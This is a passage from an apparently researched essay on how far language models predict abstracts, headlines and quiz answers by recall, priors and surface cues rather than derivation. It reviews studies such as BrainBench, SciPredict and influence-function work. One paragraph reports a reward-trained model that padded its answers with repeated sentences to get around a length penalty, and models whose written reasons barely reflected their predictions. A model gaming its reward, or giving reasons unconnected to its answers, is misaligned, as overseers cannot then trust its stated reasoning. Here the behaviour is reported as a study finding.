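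In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how recall depends on the amount of relevant text. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000. The count is rough, because in a sample of 300 questions with one counted document each, only 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

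Rare facts might simply be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model for one pass over a web corpus. They then deleted every document relevant to a sample of quiz questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained again for one pass. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those with few, most of which the first model had already got wrong. People given the necessary background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so those questions were not harder in themselves.

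Kandpal and colleagues estimated from the trend across BLOOM models that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. This estimate assumed 2022 training methods, and later models have improved, but the dependence on frequency has persisted. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found it in every model it tested whose training data are public, for both the frequency of an entity and the frequency of the particular name used in the question. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes failures on low-frequency knowledge as persistent even though larger models do better on average.

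*MemoReason* (2026) compared OLMo-3-7B-Think's answers about documents before and after invented names replaced the real ones. If familiar names help the model recall stored facts, the replacement should hurt its answers most in documents with frequent names. Across 100 documents, the correlation between name frequency and the effect of the replacement was −0.10, with a confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.03. This result casts more doubt on name counts as a measure of recall than on the effect of repetition, because the documents contained the necessary facts and a name's frequency is only a loose guide to how often the training data stated a particular fact about it.

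Language models seem to know especially little about academic work. In *Head-to-Tail* (2023), GPT-4 correctly answered only 16% of questions about the most popular academic entities. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, among 100 bibliographic records produced by a model, those of highly cited papers were much more accurate. Accuracy levelled off near a log citation count of 7, which is about 1,100 citations if the logarithm is natural. A paper's findings are repeated less often than its authors, title and year, which appear in every citation. If a model needs about a thousand citations to reproduce a record reliably, it is unlikely to recall the result of a paper with twenty.

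### What fits in the weights

Whether large models can recall nearly everything depends on how much they can store. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the limit by training small transformers on random sequences, each with 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Because random sequences have no pattern to learn, any bits the trained model saves in describing the data must come from memory. As the researchers added sequences, the amount stored rose and then stopped at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Other researchers had earlier estimated about 2.

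One of the models that Morris and colleagues mention has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), or one bit for every 520 training tokens. If each token contains two bits of information that general patterns of language don't predict, the training data contains 30 trillion bits of such information, about a thousand times what the model can store.

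The model can't memorize the corpus, but it might still memorize the conclusions. Whether a drug worked is at most one bit, and one bit for each of fifty million abstracts would take up less than 0.2% of this model's capacity. Tying each bit to the right paper would take more, and names, dates and phrases compete for the same space, but there would seem to be room. The greater obstacle is that the conclusions aren't repeated enough in the corpus.

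The experiments with random sequences support this. Morris and colleagues trained models for a million steps with 2,048 sequences per step, so training on a dataset of eight million sequences repeated each one about 256 times. One model stored about 3.6 million bits from smaller datasets, which were repeated more often, but only about 2 million from this one. The model had room for more but too few repetitions to store it. The capacity estimate therefore describes what a model can store after hundreds of passes through the data, far more than training on web text usually makes.

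Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text from which they had carefully removed duplicates, then asked them to complete passages from the first 32 tokens. With a small dataset, the models could reproduce every training passage. With a large one, they completed training passages no more often than unseen passages, and their successes came from general patterns, such as the usual ending of a stock phrase.

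Morris and colleagues theorize that a model with more data than it can store has to share information between examples, which leads it to generalize. This only partly supports the argument for derivation, because the shared information could be a prior such as "published antidepressant trials usually report success", which covers thousands of abstracts and takes up very little capacity.

### How much text repeats earlier text

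Another way to estimate how much recall can predict is to search for repeated strings without using a neural network. For *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built an index of 360 billion tokens of text and used it to predict new documents. At each position, their program finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the index and predicts the next token from what followed that run there. A prediction counted as correct when the program gave the actual next token a probability above one half.

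The program predicted 47% of tokens correctly, compared with 29% for a version that could look at only the last four tokens. When it found a match of at least 15 tokens, it was right more than 75% of the time. Nearly half of the tokens in human writing therefore seem predictable by looking them up, without using grammar or reasoning.

But most of these tokens are not conclusions. The program did well at finishing long words, common phrases and names that had already begun, such as the second half of "Trinity College". Liu, Min and colleagues note that it was poor at factual knowledge, such as predicting the first token of a name. The matches were also short, with a median of six tokens. If an abstract reads "in patients with relapsing depression, drug X" and drug X isn't in the index, the program can match the end of that text only on the most common fragments of the drug's name. It then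 predicts whatever usually follows those fragments, which is at best a crude prior.

The 47% doesn't include recall from near-copies of the test documents. The researchers removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test documents so that the program couldn't copy answers from them. This makes the test fair for new text, but real training data can contain some of those duplicates. Later work such as *MemoReason*, which took its name frequencies from the index, has used it for counting rather than predicting.

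### Recognizing a paper without recalling its result

The evidence so far concerns exposure. Two audits from 2026 directly checked whether today's largest models remember most published results.

*PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested how well models can predict whether a conference accepted a paper. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, published its 2025 decisions before the December 2025 knowledge cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. To check for recall, the researchers asked GPT-5.5 about 200 ICLR papers, half of them accepted, using five different prompts. Given only the title, the model claimed to remember the decision for 30% of the 2025 papers and 7% of the 2026 papers. The drop fits the cutoff, so the model probably did remember some of the 2025 decisions.

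The recalled decisions were no better than chance. GPT-5.5 answered "accept" for 65% of the ICLR papers it claimed to remember. Its accuracy was 44% when accepted and rejected papers were weighted equally, so that always favouring one answer would not help. When it later read the papers and predicted the decisions, it was right on 58% of the 121 papers it had recognized and 65% of the 78 others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

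Konan and colleagues also tested papers from several other conferences, where the evidence for recall is less clear. Given only the titles of the 2024 papers in that set, GPT-5.5 answered that it remembered 44% of the decisions, and it was right about 82% of those. Some of these answers could come from recall, but they could also come from a prior. People discuss accepted papers more, so a model that answers "accept" whenever a title is familiar will often be right.

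The other audit tested whether a model could recall numerical results. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse the data of 180 studies published between 2009 and 2018. To check whether it already knew the results, they gave it each paper's reference and claim, without the data, and asked for the main finding and test statistic. The model reported knowing 14 of the 180 papers. None of the effect sizes it recalled came within 0.20 of the published one on a standard scale (Cohen's d) where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. With the data, it came within 0.20 in half of the studies that yielded an estimate.

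This is good evidence against a detailed memory of ordinary results, but it doesn't show whether the model remembered their direction. The claim in the prompt already gave the direction, so the model didn't have to recall it. The prompt also told the model not to guess and let it answer "unknown", which may have hidden faint memories. The sample was also small, at 14 papers. Even if the model had offered a number for all of them, zero hits would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 19%.

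Both audits relied on asking the model, and a failure to answer doesn't prove that the weights contain nothing useful. A memory too faint for the model to report could still raise the probability of "reduced" in an abstract from 70% to 80%, which would lower the loss by 0.13. *PaperScorer* included a test closer to prediction, in which GPT-5.5 had to continue an abstract from its title. The overlap with the real abstract was at most 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even unrelated abstracts normally overlap more than that, because they share words such as "the" and "we", so the model probably declined to write anything in most cases. A better test would measure the loss on the exact words of the conclusion for models trained with and without the documents that repeat it.

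### Which documents an answer depends on

Ruis and colleagues estimated which training documents had made a model more likely to produce a given answer. They studied two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions in simple mathematics. For each question, they ranked the same 5 million documents, a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from the training data.

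Removing each document and training again would have been impossibly expensive, so they used influence functions, which estimate the effect from gradients. If f is the log-probability of the model's answer, the influence of a document x is

−∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss on the document, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. The product −H⁻¹∇L(x) estimates how the weights would move if the document counted slightly more in training. Multiplying this product by ∇f gives the estimated change in the answer's log-probability.

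Ruis and colleagues found the answer among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the reasoning questions, they found the answer twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. The sample alone doesn't explain this absence, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, it included documents that contained the answer to one of the steps, but those documents didn't rank among the top 500.

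The documents that influenced answers to the reasoning questions more often showed a method. For the 20 questions about the slope of the line between two points, code or formulas for calculating slopes appeared among the 100 most influential documents for 16 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers differed. Control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly didn't show this pattern, and documents that helped with one factual question mostly had no influence on the other factual questions.

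This contrast is expected if the models recall facts and apply methods. But an influence score measures the effect of a single document, which makes it hard to interpret for the simplest arithmetic. So many pages state that 3 × 7 = 21 that removing one would change almost nothing, even if the model only recalls the answer. Low influence can therefore mean either that a model doesn't rely on stored answers or that it has seen the answer too often for one page to matter. The slope questions are better evidence, because few pages contain the same two points.

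Another weakness is that the sample of 2.5 billion tokens might miss rare documents the models rely on, which Ruis and colleagues acknowledge but consider unlikely for such simple mathematics. Their estimates also treat the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed, and leave out the later training on instructions. They chose types of question that the models already answered correctly at least 80% of the time. The most important limitation for result-first text is that the models wrote out their steps before answering, and the influence scores covered those steps as well as the answer. The study is therefore evidence that training on worked methods helps a model reason in writing, but it does not show whether the same documents help it derive an answer without writing out the steps.

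## How far surface cues and priors predict abstracts, headlines and quiz answers

Few pages repeat the result of an ordinary abstract, so a model usually has to predict it without recall. It can still use the wording, the preceding sentences and what it has learned about the results such texts usually report. Researchers have measured how well these cues and priors predict new scientific results, future events and answers to quiz questions.

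### Two versions of an abstract

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a test built from 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract with the same background and methods but a different result. For example, they replaced "decreases" with "increases", or swapped the roles of two brain regions, and then adjusted the rest to keep the abstract consistent. Test-takers have to pick the original.

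The models made this choice without writing anything. Luo and colleagues calculated the perplexity of each version,

PPL = exp[−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

where t is the number of tokens, and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. The expression in brackets is the average cross-entropy loss, so the test uses the same quantity that training reduces. Both versions start with the same words, so the choice depends on the altered words and what follows them.

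The models averaged 81.4% accuracy and 171 human experts averaged 63.4%. Guessing would give 50%. The experts had ten years of research experience on average. Counting only the answers from people who rated their own expertise on the topic in the top 20% raised human accuracy to 66.2%. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones.

To check for memorization, Luo and colleagues compared each text's perplexity with how well an ordinary compression program shrank it. Text that compresses badly but that the model predicts easily has probably been memorized. The Gettysburg Address fit this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts didn't, and neither did scientific papers that were definitely in some models' training data. The measure therefore detects heavily repeated text but misses papers that appeared only once in training. As a better check, the researchers trained versions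 of GPT-2, an older and much smaller OpenAI design, from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, leaving out preprints and the test abstracts. The largest version, with 774 million parameters, scored 72%, so a model can beat the experts without the results being in its training data.

Surface cues in the altered words don't explain the scores either. When the models saw only the single sentences containing an altered result, their accuracy dropped sharply, even though any awkward phrasing left by the editing would still have been there. They did better when those sentences were mixed with sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield, and better still with the real abstracts. The models were therefore using information about the particular study as well as general knowledge of the subfield.

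Some of the score comes from text after the result. Luo and colleagues report that a model ended up choosing correctly on 20% of the abstracts it had wrong at the first altered words. Later sentences, such as the closing interpretation, must have changed the model's choice in these cases. A model that has to predict a conclusion at the point where the text states it can't use those sentences.

### The expected result

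The background of an abstract often reveals what the researchers hoped to find. Suppose they write that dopamine signals reward and that reward might help animals unlearn a fear, then describe stimulating dopamine neurons in frightened mice. A reader will predict that the mice unlearned their fear faster. To do so, the reader needs to understand the text and know that published studies tend to confirm their hypotheses, but doesn't need to know how the brain unlearns fear.

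The prior that a study confirmed its hypothesis can be strong. Always choosing the expected result would score 87% on BrainBench, more than the models scored, if neuroscience papers confirmed their hypotheses as often as the published antidepressant trials reported success and if every background section revealed the hypothesis. Neither condition is likely to hold fully, and positive results are much rarer in some fields, such as intensive care.

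The experts' score makes this explanation less convincing. They read the same background sections and presumably knew that journals prefer positive results, yet they got only 63% right. Perhaps they didn't think to use that knowledge, or perhaps the hints are too faint for people to notice but models learn them from hundreds of thousands of papers. Testing models on abstracts whose background describes two rival hypotheses without favouring either would help settle this.

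A cruder prior, that published results are usually positive, doesn't help much on BrainBench because both versions of an abstract typically report an effect. It helps more in ordinary prediction, where a model has to choose between "reduced" and "did not reduce". BrainBench therefore leaves out one of the easiest ways for a model to get better at predicting whole abstracts.

### Small models and reversed text

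The smallest GPT-2 that Luo and colleagues trained had 124 million parameters and scored 63%, almost the same as the experts. They trained it on 1.3 billion tokens from about 333,000 neuroscience abstracts and 123,000 full articles. Such a small network seems unlikely to understand the brain as well as people who have studied it for ten years.

Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, then trained the same three sizes of GPT-2 on the same papers with their letters in reverse order. The reversed models had higher perplexity but were at least as accurate on BrainBench as the normal ones, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

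A model trained on reversed text sees the result first and then has to predict the methods. If m stands for the methods and r for the result, the rules of probability give

p(m) × p(r | m) = p(r) × p(m | r)

so a perfect predictor would give an abstract the same total probability in either direction. To choose the original version, it is enough to know which methods and results tend to occur together. This is the best evidence for the view that patterns in the literature are sufficient, since a model that learned them wouldn't need to work from the methods to the result.

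The models also differed from the experts in which abstracts they found hard. Luo and colleagues ranked the abstracts by difficulty and found an average correlation of 0.69 between models, but only 0.09 between models and experts. This suggests that the models use different information from people, but the small number of expert judgments also pushes the second correlation towards zero. Each expert judged six of the 200 abstracts, so each abstract received only about five judgments. Chance therefore has a large effect on how hard an abstract appears to be for people.

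Another view is that choosing between two options can't reveal how a model predicts results. Suppose a model gives the true result a probability of 2% and the altered one 1%. It will choose correctly, although it would almost never produce the true result itself. The choice also can't show whether the model relied on having seen similar methods lead to similar results or reasoned that blocking an inhibitory neuron should increase activity further along the circuit.

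Luo, Rechardt and colleagues weren't trying to test reasoning. They also had GPT-4 write altered abstracts, and told it that the changes should test knowledge of neuroscience, not reasoning ability. They suspect that results in this field depend on "many noisy intertwined signals", in which case writing out a chain of thought wouldn't help. Their results suggest that patterns are probably enough to match experts on this test. It's less clear whether larger models add another 18 points by learning more patterns or by doing some derivation.

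### Predicting results without a second version

Models do much worse when they have to produce the result. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 prediction tasks based on physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Each task describes the set-up and the measurements and requires a prediction of the outcome. About 40% of the tasks are multiple choice, 32% require an answer in words, and 28% require a number within a range set by experts. Fifteen models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 14% to 26% without web search. Experts in matching fields scored about 20%.

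Even these low scores include some lucky guesses. The multiple-choice tasks have three or four options, so if only one is correct, guessing gets 25 to 33% of them right, which would add 10 to 13 percentage points to the overall score. The experts therefore scored only about seven to ten points higher than someone would by guessing on the multiple-choice tasks and getting everything else wrong.

Accuracy was generally highest on multiple choice, lower on answers in words and lowest on numerical answers. The formats covered different experiments, so some formats may have had harder ones. To check, Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from the multiple-choice tasks and retested the models on the same experiments, and accuracy fell for nearly all the models.

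One task about monkeys shows how options can help. Researchers compared white-faced and brown capuchins on how well they tolerated each other while feeding and how well they solved puzzles. The options are that the species were equal on both measures, that the white-faced monkeys scored higher on both, that they scored lower on both, or that they were more tolerant but worse at puzzles. You can discard the first because studies that find no difference are less likely to be published. If you guess that the researchers expected tolerance to help with problem solving, you can also discard the last. This leaves two options without any knowledge of capuchins. (The white-faced monkeys scored lower on both.)

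A number is harder to guess in this way. In another task, the correct answer is 0.0022 seconds, the average duration of a fast electrical process in a light-sensitive electrode. A general prior about published results doesn't help predict that number, but a similar experiment can sometimes provide a much better prior. When asked for a ratio measured in collisions between gold nuclei, one expert answered 0.4, the top of the accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40. The expert rated the question as very feasible to answer without running the experiment, partly because an earlier run of the same experiment had found about 0.4.

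Ratings like this help show how many of the outcomes could have been predicted at all. The experts were right about 5% of the time when they thought that only an experiment could give the answer, and about 80% of the time when they thought the outcome was fully predictable. They averaged about 20%, so they can have rated at most about a fifth of the outcomes they predicted as fully predictable, and most were undetermined as far as they could tell. The models' own ratings were almost useless as a guide to their accuracy, but their accuracy rose with the experts' ratings. The models may have derived the predictable outcomes from known principles, or they may have known of similar experiments, as the expert on gold collisions did.

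Giving the models relevant background facts raised their accuracy by about three points on average. The models could already recall more than 70% of these facts when Sehwag and colleagues tested them separately, yet most did better when the prompt included the facts they could recall than when it included only the ones they couldn't. Evidently, a model doesn't always use a premise stored in its weights. This is a problem for silent derivation, because an abstract seldom lists the relevant facts before its result.

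Format explains only part of the difference between BrainBench and SciPredict. The experiments come from different fields, and the SciPredict reviewers made sure the wrong options were plausible. But the models in SciPredict were newer and more capable, which should have made the gap smaller. Models released since then may score higher. An accuracy of 81% on BrainBench is still weak evidence of how often a model could have stated the result without seeing it.

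### Which research idea wins

Researchers can also train a model directly on outcomes. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public rankings of AI methods for language tasks. They removed results, names and dates, then asked models which idea had scored higher on a given benchmark. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the higher-scoring idea in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

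An untrained model with 8 billion parameters scored 20%, largely because it often changed its choice when the order of the two ideas changed. After training on the outcomes of about 10,600 pairs, it scored 77.1% on new ideas while giving only a label. GPT-5 scored 61.1% even at its highest reasoning setting. Predicting research results in one field therefore doesn't seem to need a very large model or a chain of thought.

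The trained model's skill was partly specific to that field. On 705 pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties, with results from 2024 or later, it scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5's 46.0%. That is well above chance, so some of what it learned transfers. General principles about why methods work would probably have transferred better, but the comparison is imperfect because the new pairs also included some with closer results.

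Restating the better idea in different words barely changed the trained models' accuracy, so they probably don't rely on surface cues in the phrasing. A prior that newer ideas win is a more plausible shortcut. On pairs with the largest difference in score, nearly all the trained models did better when the newer idea had won. The descriptions contain no dates, but a model can often guess them from the techniques. Newer methods usually beat older ones, so this prior is useful, but it doesn't help predict which of two new ideas will win.

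Mule and colleagues also trained some models to reason in writing before predicting, and rewarded them for correct predictions. One model stopped writing any reasoning partway through training. When the researchers penalized short responses, it repeated a few sentences before its answer, and it still scored 72.7%. Another model often gave superficial reasons, for instance that an idea was "more recent", yet had the highest score on the pairs from other fields, 49.1%. Neither model's written reasons can have contributed much to its predictions, although both models may have worked out some of the answers without writing the steps down.

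### Headlines

A headline usually comes at the top of the page, so the model has almost no text to reason from when it predicts one. Any facts that would help have to come from its weights, which often lack facts that appear on only a few pages.

A prior works best for recurring events. Suppose a central bank has left its interest rate unchanged at eight of its last ten meetings. Given a headline about the next meeting that starts with "Central bank", a model can assign "holds" a probability of about 80% without analysing the economy. The prior should reflect how often something happens among the events that reach the news. A volcano is quiet on most days, but a headline that begins with its name probably reports an eruption. Journalists select events much as journals select trials, and this selection makes headlines and abstracts easier to predict.

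Other headlines can be derived from known facts. For example, a football club that is four points from safety with one match left can't avoid relegation, because a win is worth only three points. A model with the league table can predict "Rovers relegated" by simple arithmetic. But it needs the table as it stood that evening, which may appear in only a few match reports. If the training data also include later articles about the club's relegation, the model may be able to recall the result without deriving it.

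Reasoning cannot derive the surprising part of a headline from earlier text. In "Magnitude 6.8 earthquake hits northern Chile", the word "hits" is easy to predict, and a prior makes Chile far more likely than Denmark, but no earlier text could have determined that this earthquake would strike Chile rather than Japan.

Forecasting tournaments provide the closest evidence for news after a model's training cutoff. Mule et al. cite Halawi et al. (2024) and Karger et al. (2025), in which language models approached the accuracy of human crowds in forecasting real-world events. These results don't measure how well models predict headlines. Headlines are harder to predict in one respect, because a forecasting question names the event and usually the possible outcomes, while a headline can be about any event. But people who write forecasting questions avoid those with obvious answers, so they leave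 out many of the recurring events that a prior predicts well.

Priors alone can also produce good forecasts, as Siu and colleagues found when they compared language models with a simple count of earlier trials. A similar test would be useful for news: a researcher could compare a model's loss on headlines from after its cutoff with that of a program based only on how often each kind of event makes the news. Any advantage for the model on cases like the relegated football club, where the facts settle the outcome, would be better evidence of derivation than a high average score.

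### Quiz answers without the question

If an answer key lists only question numbers and letters, a model that hasn't memorized it can only guess. When the four letters are equally common, the lowest average loss it can achieve is log 4, or about 1.39 nats per answer. If the questions and options come before the key, they give the model more information, a surprising amount of which is in the options.

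A simple prior predicts quiz answers only slightly better than guessing. In *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026), a rule that ignores the question and picks the option that was most often correct in the training questions got 28% of 3,842 questions right. Guessing among four options would get 25%.

Language models can do better by comparing the options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on questions kept out of training.

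| Test | Accuracy by guessing | Accuracy without the question |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version with more options | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA, specialist questions | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro, questions about images | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2, questions about common misconceptions | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 25% | 93% |

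One cause is that language models wrote many of the wrong options. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to increase the number of options from four to ten. Accuracy without the question rose slightly, from 39 to 41%, even though more options should make guessing harder. The added options probably differ in style from the ones people wrote. HellaSwag, an older test, combines human-written correct answers with machine-written wrong ones, and the trained model scored 87% on it. The model did even better on GoldenSwag, a corrected version meant to remove such cues.

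The two-option test, TruthfulQA v2, allows a simple calculation. Let P be the distribution of option pairs with the correct one first and Q the distribution with the correct one second. If both orders are equally common, the highest possible accuracy without the question is

½ + ½ × TV(P, Q)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. An accuracy of 83% means that the distance is at least about 0.66. Chandak and colleagues note that any one model gives only a lower bound, because a better model might find cues that this one missed.

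A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly without seeing the question isn't always using a shortcut. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models a few worked examples and the answer options, but not the question. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the models did significantly better than always choosing the most common letter, by as much as 33 percentage points. The researchers then tested three explanations for this result.

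To look for memorization, the researchers kept the question but made all four options identical, left them blank or removed them. Only a model that had memorized the letter of the correct answer could then succeed, and none did much better than the baseline. A model could still have memorized the answer's wording and recognized it among the normal options. The researchers then showed the models each option separately. On two of the three tests, the models did worse than when they saw all the options together, so they must have been comparing the options. For example, if three options in a mathematics question are odd numbers and one is even, the even one stands out.

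Finally, Balepur and colleagues asked the models to guess the missing question and then answer it. This worked about as well as choosing from the options directly. They examined 43 cases from a science test in which one model chose the correct answer and had invented a question that one of the options could answer. In 42% of these cases, the invented question meant the same as the original. From options such as "chlorophyll", "haemoglobin", "insulin" and "keratin", a model might guess that the question is about the green pigment in plants. Answering it then takes the same knowledge as answering the original question. Accuracy without the question therefore reflects some ordinary knowledge and inference as well as surface cues.

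Chandak and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion parameters on the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, both with answer options and with the question alone. The model scored much higher with options. Agreement between the two formats on which problems the model could solve was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the correct option but couldn't produce the answer itself.

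Some of that difference comes from checking the options, which is legitimate mathematics. If a problem asks for a solution of x³ − 2x = 21, a model can try each option and find that 3 works, which is easier than solving the equation. It then works out the correct option from the question, though it doesn't derive the answer from scratch. Multiple choice can therefore make a model look better at mathematics through checking as well as cues in the options.

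### When the model has the whole text

A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it has one. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a set of 820 commonsense questions to detect models that rely too much on the options. They tested 12 models with both the questions and the options and found no such reliance. Even on tests with strong cues, a high score may therefore come mostly from knowledge. Training can also make a model use cues it previously ignored. On MMLU-Pro, the model Chandak and colleagues used scored 23% without the question before they trained it on the options and 41% afterwards.

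Models use the background and methods in abstracts, because accuracy falls without them. But a model could use them either as premises or as hints about what the researchers expected. Distinguishing between these would require altering the experiment so that the correct result changes, without revealing the expected one.

One SciPredict task shows how difficult this is. Researchers stimulated or inhibited dopamine inputs to two parts of the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, while mice were unlearning a fear. Stimulating the inputs to the posterior part sped up unlearning, and inhibiting them slowed it down. Stimulating the inputs to the anterior part interfered with unlearning, but inhibiting them had no reliable effect. A model that assumes inhibition does the opposite of stimulation would be right about the posterior part but wrong about the anterior part. Predicting all four results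 correctly would be much better evidence of derivation, if something known before the experiment could have explained the exception.

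## How much loss the shortcuts leave behind

A model that predicts 90% of conclusions correctly from cues and priors may still gain a lot from deriving them, or very little. We can't tell which from accuracy alone, because training reduces cross-entropy loss, which depends on the model's confidence as well as on which answer it favoured. The loss gap measures how much derivation could still reduce the loss. It is the expected loss of the best shortcut predictor minus that of the best predictor that can use the same shortcuts and also derive conclusions.

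### Predictors with limited computation

Shannon's information theory measures what a predictor with unlimited computation could learn from a text. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure what a limited predictor could learn. They choose a set V of permitted predictors, called a predictive family, and define the lowest expected loss within it:

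H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

Here X is the text so far, Y is the conclusion, and f[x](y) is the probability that the predictor f gives to y after seeing x. The usable information in X is how much seeing X lowers this loss.

Let S be the family of predictors that use only recall, surface cues and priors, and let D contain all of S plus predictors that derive. The loss gap is then

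G = H_S(Y | X) − H_D(Y | X)

Xu and colleagues prove that adding predictors to a family never raises its lowest loss, so G can't be negative. They also show that the family of all possible predictors reaches Shannon's conditional entropy H(Y | X), which is the loss that no predictor can remove. The loss of the best shortcut predictor therefore has three parts:

H_S = H + (H_D − H) + G

The middle part is loss that only a predictor with more computation than D allows could remove. This loss can be large for encrypted text. Xu and colleagues point out that an RSA-encrypted message and its plain version contain the same Shannon information about anything one might want to predict, since unlimited computation can turn either into the other. But a limited predictor can use almost none of the information in the encrypted version. In Christiano's encrypted rock-paper-scissors game, the gap is large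 if derivation can take any amount of computation, but zero if D includes only what a network can compute in one forward pass. The argument for silent derivation depends on this narrower D.

The shortcut family S also needs a limit. With unlimited memory, a lookup table of every conclusion ever published would count as recall, so S should include only what a model of a given size could have stored from earlier text.

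Researchers can also keep the predictors fixed and change their inputs. *Data Checklist* (2024), a method for testing datasets, uses conditional usable information, which excludes what chosen attributes of the input contribute. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes this quantity as the usable information beyond what another variable provides. If that variable is the wording of a paper's title, the measure shows how much usable information the rest of the abstract adds. Some of that information could still come from other cues, so the result doesn't measure derivation.

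### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A certain kind of conclusion has two possible outcomes, and one of them occurs 80% of the time. Cues raise accuracy to 90%, and derivation raises it to 97%. Assume that each predictor is equally confident in every case and right as often as it expects to be. If its accuracy is a, its average loss in bits is

−a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

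One nat, the unit of the natural-logarithm losses given so far, is about 1.44 bits.

| What the predictor uses | Accuracy | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 1.000 |
| Base rate | 80% | 0.722 |
| Base rate and cues | 90% | 0.469 |
| Base rate, cues and derivation | 97% | 0.194 |

Derivation lowers the loss from 0.469 to 0.194 bits per conclusion, a drop of about 0.275 bits. This is slightly more than the cues lower it, even though derivation adds seven points of accuracy and the cues add ten, because a predictor that is right 97% of the time can safely be much more confident than one that is right 90% of the time. Accuracy can therefore make shortcuts look closer to the best possible prediction than they are.

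If one token in 500 is a conclusion of this kind, derivation would save 0.275/500, or about 0.00055 bits per token, averaged over all text. That would lower an average loss of 2.5 bits per token by about 0.02%. But 10 trillion tokens of training text would include 20 billion such conclusions, and derivation would save about 5.5 billion bits on them.

A skeptic can cite derivation's small average saving, because in Kulveit's cognitive economy derivation competes with many mundane improvements. If commas make up one token in 20 and better punctuation saves 0.02 bits on each comma, it saves an average of 0.001 bits per token, nearly twice what derivation would save.

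Someone who expects the network to derive conclusions can cite the total number of bits saved. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a million-parameter procedure occupies 3.6 million bits and saves about 1,500 times as many. Storing 20 billion conclusions would take far more space than the procedure does. The total is the right figure for deciding whether the procedure is worth its space in the network, but the skeptic can reply that the same million parameters might save more bits if the network used them for something else.

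The learning signal depends on whether a slightly better derivation would already predict some of these conclusions slightly better. Neither figure measures this, because both compare two finished predictors. Rarity alone wouldn't remove the signal, since a batch of six million tokens would contain about 12,000 of these conclusions.

The size of the gap also depends heavily on the kind of text. The drug trials with 400 and 100 patients had a 79% and a 28% chance of reaching significance. Suppose each size accounts for half of the abstracts. If journals published every trial, doing the statistics would lower the loss by about 0.20 bits compared with knowing only the overall success rate. Selective publication raises the two rates to 95% and 78%, which shrinks the gap to about 0.05 bits. Even 0.05 bits overstates what derivation adds, because a model could learn that large trials succeed more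 often without doing any statistics.

### Letting a model think before it predicts

The gap is difficult to measure directly because nobody has the best possible shortcut predictor to compare with a model. Several groups have instead let a model write out thoughts before predicting a token and checked whether its predictions improved.

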